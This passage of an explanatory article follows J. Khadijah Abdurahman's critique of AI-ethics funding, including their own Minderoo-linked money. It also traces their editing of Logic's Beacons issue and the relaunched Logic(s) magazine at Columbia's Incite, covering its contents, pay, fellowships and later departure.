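Reviews of clinical trials partly support the letter's complaint about sponsored audits. Young and colleagues cite several which found that company-funded trials tended to favour the sponsor's product, even when the methods were sound, because of choices about what to publish and how to interpret it. This evidence applies directly to the pymetrics paper but less to the Koch grant, because the foundation was not selling a product that the UCLA institute tested. A funder with strong views on regulation could still affect which questions an institute studies.

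FAccT's organisers defended what Irani describes as a big tent, or "maintaining a table". She thought this rested on a fantasy that the free exchange of ideas would lead to the right result. Abdurahman thought no conference could bridge the gap between people who reject the police and people who work for them. But the big tent did make room for opponents, including Young and colleagues, who presented their attack on FAccT at FAccT. They were aware that doing so was in tension with their own argument that critics who take part end up lending authority to corporate research.

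Abdurahman proposed a rival conference, perhaps beginning with three workshops. They doubted that enough people would volunteer, and conceded that nobody in their network could match FAccT's capacity to organise. FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures for 2022, with an optional form on the funder's role at each stage of a project. These disclosures address part of the letter by letting readers see who paid, but researchers can still accept money from anyone.

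### Accepting money they object to

Abdurahman's own funding is a hard test of these principles. They say it began after the 2020 essay, when Safiya Noble, a UCLA scholar of race and search engines, jokingly asked whether they had health insurance. Abdurahman replied that they were "actually poor". Noble and Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, then helped them find funding. Abdurahman describes this as a duty of care, and says the two did the same for others. Abdurahman had attacked AI ethics in the essay, and it led prominent people in and around the field to support them. That counts against the idea that the field simply shuts out its critics, though the help depended on two individuals.

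Some of the money came indirectly, through AI Now, from Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation. Abdurahman objects to its source, which they connect with the dispossession of Aboriginal land. They also say that Minderoo's founder has championed using algorithms to allocate welfare benefits, much like the practice they study in New York. By their own standards, Minderoo looks at least as objectionable as Koch. Abdurahman justified taking the money by citing scarcity, both their own and that of collaborators they did not want to ask to work for nothing.

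Abdurahman also used a grant from a UCLA incubator to support six projects, with recipients in Kashmir and Oromia. They put the grant at about $50,000 in total and thought Minderoo funded the incubator. They required no reports, giving the recipients the same freedom that university funders had given Abdurahman.

Redistribution is a real benefit, and it makes the charge of hypocrisy less damaging. Abdurahman never said that researchers could avoid all complicity. Abdurahman's rule was to push where a refusal might change something, and they saw no such opportunity with Minderoo because they thought few Americans knew its reputation. Yet they had exposed a little-known funder at UCLA. Freedom from interference is also a weak defence. Goldenfein recalled that the Privacy Law Scholars Conference had used it in 2019 to justify sponsorship by Palantir, a surveillance contractor, saying that sponsors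 had no influence over the programme. Academics kept up the pressure until the conference dropped the company. Abdurahman said they did not know how to deal with the harm behind the money.

Smaller organisations can also say they need the money. After Gebru's exit, Hanna and others asked groups to stop taking Google's money. Queer in AI and Black in AI agreed, as did Widening NLP, as far as Hanna could remember. Others replied that Google gave them very little but that their programmes would suffer without it. Hanna offered no general rule for such cases, and would be badly placed to impose one after accepting Minderoo money for lack of alternatives.

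In *Economies of Virtue*, the editors trace much of this dependence to the loss of public funding, which pushes universities and their staff towards industry. Whittaker, in a separate interview in the book, argues for secure work and a strong social wage, so that fewer researchers need money from a company or foundation. Until then, she does not expect everyone to take the same risks, for example people whose visas depend on their jobs or people with chronic illnesses who need insurance from their employer.

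## Editing Logic(s)

Ben Tarnoff, who had helped launch Logic, read "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics" in December 2020 and messaged Abdurahman on Twitter, hoping they would write for the magazine. A couple of weeks later, Abdurahman replied that they would rather edit a whole issue. Logic had started publishing in early 2017 with a manifesto that called most writing about technology "shallow and pointless". Tarnoff thought that claim had become harder to defend as reporting on the industry improved, and he saw the proposal as a way for the magazine to evolve. We Be Imagining and Logic made the issue together and published it in December 2021 as issue 15, *Beacons*. Logic advertised it as a strategy and vision for "abolitionist technologies".

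### Beacons

Abdurahman's editorial, *A Body of Work That Cannot Be Ignored* (2021), starts with the Franck Report of June 1945, in which a committee of Manhattan Project scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, urged President Truman not to use the atomic bomb against Japan. They suggested demonstrating it on a desert or a barren island, or keeping it secret for as long as possible, and warned of a nuclear arms race. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later. Abdurahman argues that these scientists understood the weapon better than anyone but misjudged the government they had built it for, and that they could have taken their knowledge to the public and helped to build a mass movement instead of waiting until the last moment to write a letter.

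Abdurahman saw the same mistake in the open letter about Timnit Gebru's exit from Google, which demanded that the company reinstate her and apologise. The letter appealed to the conscience of a corporation whose business depended on the technology Gebru had criticised. Abdurahman wanted people to share what they knew about refusing such technologies or limiting their harm, and to form alliances among workers, tenants and technologists.

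This is a persuasive criticism of appeals to conscience, but the comparison of the two letters is looser. Franck's committee was advising a wartime government, while the Google letter was public and its thousands of signatures were at least a start on the organising Abdurahman wanted. Abdurahman also mentions that former Manhattan Project scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, after the bombings, but never asks whether this was a late version of the public effort they accuse the scientists of neglecting.

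The editorial draws on Black studies because Abdurahman thinks technical training, even with an ethics course added, can't explain the economic and racial order that technology serves. In their interview with SA Smythe for the issue, Abdurahman joked that techno-capitalism leaves humanity in the care of people who never studied the humanities. Smythe distinguishes "Black study", a commitment to Black life and freedom, from the university discipline of Black Studies, which the US government funded heavily at its founding in the 1960s. Drawing on Black study, Smythe dates catastrophe to 1492 and European contact with the Americas, and thinks it has never stopped. On this view, a new surveillance tool is a continuation of that catastrophe. The Bulletin's Doomsday Clock, by contrast, represents catastrophe as an event that may be coming.

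Black studies scholars had not made technology a central subject, and Abdurahman did not claim that the field had an analysis of it ready to use. Abolitionist organisers were right to reject technical fixes for prisons, but they often missed how much prisons relied on technology. The issue was meant to introduce these groups to one another. It included Julian Posada's essay on Venezuelans who label data for AI systems for low pay, a graphic story about internet shutdowns in Kashmir, poetry from prison and a zine for tweens by neta bomani.

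### The handover

Abdurahman and Xiaowei Wang (2022), a cofounder of *Logic* and its creative director, announced in *Logic(s)* on 21 December that they would take over the magazine in January. Subscriptions were the magazine's only source of revenue, most of the core team worked unpaid, and burnout was a constant worry. *Logic* had always paid its contributors, but the small budget made it hard to publish more work by poor writers and by Black, trans, disabled or queer writers of colour.

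The two editors planned "the first queer Black and Asian tech magazine". They meant the words to describe their theoretical and political approach as well as themselves. They called *Beacons* the pilot. They committed to covering more international issues, especially in Asia and on the African continent, and to practising what they called "marrying our thought to the poor".

The second commitment, marrying one's thought to the poor, means working with the concepts that impoverished Black people, other marginalised people and people without jobs use to understand the world. It sounds like "centering the most harmed", a phrase the editors rejected. They thought that idea dominated liberal discussion of technology policy and reduced poor people to a site of harm for outsiders to examine. In an article about a mother under investigation by ACS, a writer who centres her would report what the investigation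 did to her. Abdurahman and Wang would also want to know how she explains the agency, and would build the analysis on her explanation.

The editors would also commission stories about automated decisions in public services, such as Medicaid eligibility, child welfare, housing for homeless people and the UN refugee agency's biometric records. They argued that journalists neglected these systems despite their scale, and that institutions tried out tools on poor people before extending them to everyone else. It is easy to check from a contents page whether the magazine covered these subjects, but much harder to tell whether a writer has thought with poor people or merely quoted them.

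Tarnoff had already made a theoretical argument for the approach in a postscript to the *Beacons* editorial, drawing on the feminist philosopher Nancy Hartsock. She held that only the standpoint of the dominated allows a full understanding of a system of domination. That claim is too strong for the systems Abdurahman studies. Parents know what a caseworker asks and what happens if they refuse, but ACS doesn't tell them when its severe-harm model has flagged their case. Most of what outsiders know about the models comes from documents. Abdurahman's research combined experience with documents, since life as a foster parent gave them reason to read the agency's tax filings. It would be enough for the magazine to claim that people subject to a system notice things that its designers and critics miss.

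Abdurahman and Wang also criticized writers on their own side for adding the terms "capitalism" and "white supremacy" to a story "like garnish". They worried that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" obscured which technology a writer meant. They promised contributors higher pay, short writing courses and close editing, and set aside money for outside facilitators in case anyone felt harmed during the process.

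Wang seems to have been part of the new leadership only briefly. The call for issue 19, reposted as Logic(s)'s *Pitches Wanted (Technology)* (2022), named both editors, but the next call, Logic(s)'s *Pitch Us*, named only Abdurahman. Bones Jones, a fashion designer, later became creative director.

### What Logic(s) published

Issue 19, *supa dupa skies (move slow and heal things)*, came out on 17 May 2023. Its title pays homage to Missy Elliott's first album and reverses Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". In the editorial, *The Rain*, the editors objected to technology companies that present their products as sentient and close to apocalyptic. They also thought critics who debunked "AI hype" helped spread it. They asked whether documenting racial harm, by itself, changed anything fundamental, and proposed spending more time on what people would want after dismantling a harmful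 system.

Phillip Vance Smith II's article on the digitisation of prison mail, written from prison, best fits the magazine's stated aims. Prisons hire private companies to run the new systems, and because officials treat the change as a purchase from a vendor, the public gets no chance to comment. The software also extends surveillance to anyone who writes to a prisoner. Smith depended on the mail system he was analysing, and his attention to procurement resembles Abdurahman's work on ACS contracts. Meredith Whittaker contributed a history of Charles Babbage's calculating engines, ancestors of the modern computer. She connects their design with the control of industrial workers and traces those methods of control to plantation management.

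The theme of issue 20, dated 15 December 2023, was "policy", a word that Abdurahman, Jones and Falco (2023), in *Policy*, wanted to separate from the state and from what they saw as timid reform. Much of the issue dealt with Abdurahman's own subject, as its contents page, Logic(s)'s *policy*, shows. An article by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had obtained data from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, argues that the county inflated both the tool's usefulness and its estimates of risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that the tool narrowed racial gaps, which is compatible with the ACLU's argument because a tool can do that and still predict less well than its owners believe. The issue also carried interviews with Victoria Copeland, one of the two people often credited with the term "family policing", and with Angela Burton, who discussed losing a job that, by the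 magazine's account, was meant to oppose the destruction of Black families.

Abdurahman's letter from the editor, "What Meaningful Words Remain To Be Said", appeared a little over two months into the war in Gaza. The letter's subtitle calls the war a genocide. Edward Ongweso Jr., the finance editor, wrote a companion article on how Israel used technology and water deprivation to weaken Palestinians' ability to resist. The two pieces took the magazine well beyond the usual range of technology journalism, though Ongweso's stayed close to the magazine's interest in how technology is used.

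The next two issues were "Medicine and the Body", dated 1 September 2024, and "Out of Place", dated 1 December 2024. The first covered the ties between medical technology and military interests. In it, Abdurahman, Jones and Falco (2024) argued that automated weapons and decision systems result from human intentions and political choices, even when computer scientists describe them as autonomous.

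Of its commitments, the magazine best kept the one to international coverage. Issues 19 and 20 covered surveillance of Uyghurs in northwest China, a SIM-card registration law in the Philippines, policing in the Indian state of Telangana and the fight to save colonial archives of Ugandan history. Logic(s) published three pieces from issue 19 in Tamil and one in Afaan Oromo, the language of the Oromo people. Translation can let the people in a story read and dispute it, though one of the Tamil pieces was about drivers in Kolkata and Bangalore, where most people speak other languages.

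Logic(s) followed its specific plans less consistently. Prison mail and child welfare, both listed in the handover announcement, appeared within two issues. Those issues did not cover Facebook's submarine cables in Djibouti, community-run networks in Appalachia or officials who moved between the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom and digital-ID regulators. They also lacked the promised column by high-school students and the book reviews, which Abdurahman and Wang had said would be tougher than the field's usual "pleasant summaries".

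Logic(s) also fell short of the three issues a year it had promised, which Logic had managed in 2022, and published two in 2023 and two in 2024. But Incite's *Logic(s) grows its team with over twenty-five new copy editors* (2024) reports that issues grew from roughly eleven articles to an average of twenty-five pieces. At those rates, the yearly total rose from about 33 to 50.

Some contributors were close to the magazine. Whittaker and Safiya Noble, who had helped Abdurahman find research funding, appeared in issues 19 and 20 respectively, and Incite's executive director, Michael Falco, contributed an essay in emoji about coming out as gay. There were reasons to include all three, but Logic(s) still relied partly on its editor's network while trying to bring in excluded voices.

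Few independent assessments of the relaunch exist. A short notice, The City Reader's *Logic(s)*, welcomes the larger format, colour pages and many images but does not assess the magazine's arguments. Incite says the relaunch "dramatically expanded" the magazine's readership but gives no circulation figures.

### Funders, pay and fellowships

Incite, the Columbia institute that had housed We Be Imagining, took in the magazine, giving Abdurahman the kind of institutional support that Logic had previously lacked. According to Incite's *Logic(s) Magazine*, the institute committed to three years of administrative and other support, aiming to make the magazine sustainable. The money came from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by the eBay founder's family. In the issue 19 editorial, the editors described the Ford and MacArthur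 support as a multi-year grant and the Omidyar money as a gift.

Much of the benefit went to contributors. The call for issue 19 offered at least $1,200 for a short essay and $2,000 for a feature. For issue 20, features of 3,000 to 4,000 words paid $3,000 to $4,000, and a poem paid at least $1,200. Incite's staff arranged payment for people anywhere in the world, including those without bank accounts. The editors thanked the staff in an editorial that also accused Columbia of displacing its neighbours through gentrification and eminent domain (the power to take private land for public use), so Columbia's support evidently left them free to criticise the university in print.

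The grants also paid for fact-checking and editing, which small magazines often cut first. In March 2024, Incite announced more than 25 new team members, including fact-checkers, copy editors and thirteen fellows who would develop and edit pieces combining criticism of technology with fiction, fashion, poetry or performance. A second fellowship, run with a computing laboratory at Penn State University, brought in six graduate students as technical consultants. They were to help the magazine explain how systems work to the people most affected by them. Logic(s) was also raising money for a fellowship for Palestinian journalists.

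A later call from Logic(s) offered contributing editors $8,000 for a year of part-time remote work, payable in two instalments in 2025. Each would commission and edit four pieces across two issues and attend up to 24 meetings and training sessions. The magazine still hoped to cover submarine cables, among other topics. Fellows would also get a Columbia email address and library access, which are valuable to a writer outside a university. Both benefits depended on the magazine staying at Columbia.

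### After Columbia

Incite now lists Logic(s) as a completed project, dated 2023 to 2025. One issue has appeared since "Out of Place", issue 23, "Land". Its undated announcement, Logic(s)'s *Issue 23*, says that the magazine had left Incite "by the skin of our teeth" and asks readers to donate, subscribe or become members. The issue is about the land beneath digital technology, including the sites of data centres. It includes a story by Gabrielle Harry in which "teletowers" mean that the children of elders don't have to learn their mother tongues.

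Neither Incite nor the announcement gives a reason for the departure. The dates fit the three years that Incite originally promised, so the agreement may have run out, but the wording of the announcement suggests a difficult exit. In either case, Incite's support had not made the magazine secure. Depending on subscribers had kept Logic poor. The grants paid for better wages and a larger staff, but these added costs that subscriptions had never covered.

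Memberships are one possible replacement. Logic(s)'s *Membership* lists tiers from $250 to $25,000 and says the money will help pay translators and fact-checkers and move editorial staff from freelance work into full-time jobs with benefits. That is an expensive goal for a magazine that has just left its host. An older Logic(s) appeal described part of each membership as a tax-deductible gift to Columbia and promised a gala in 2025–2026.

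In 2026 Logic(s) still stated in its shop that it published twice a year, and it listed "Land" as the latest issue. It had published one new issue in the thirteen months or more since December 2024, fewer than that schedule requires.

Abdurahman probably still edits Logic(s), though the evidence for 2026 is not firm. Incite lists Abdurahman as editor in chief and Sucheta Ghoshal, their partner in the Otherwise School, as managing editor, but only for the project that ended in 2025. An undated Georgetown Law biography also lists Abdurahman as editor in chief and says their research still focuses on predictive risk modelling in "family policing" and on technology in the Horn of Africa.
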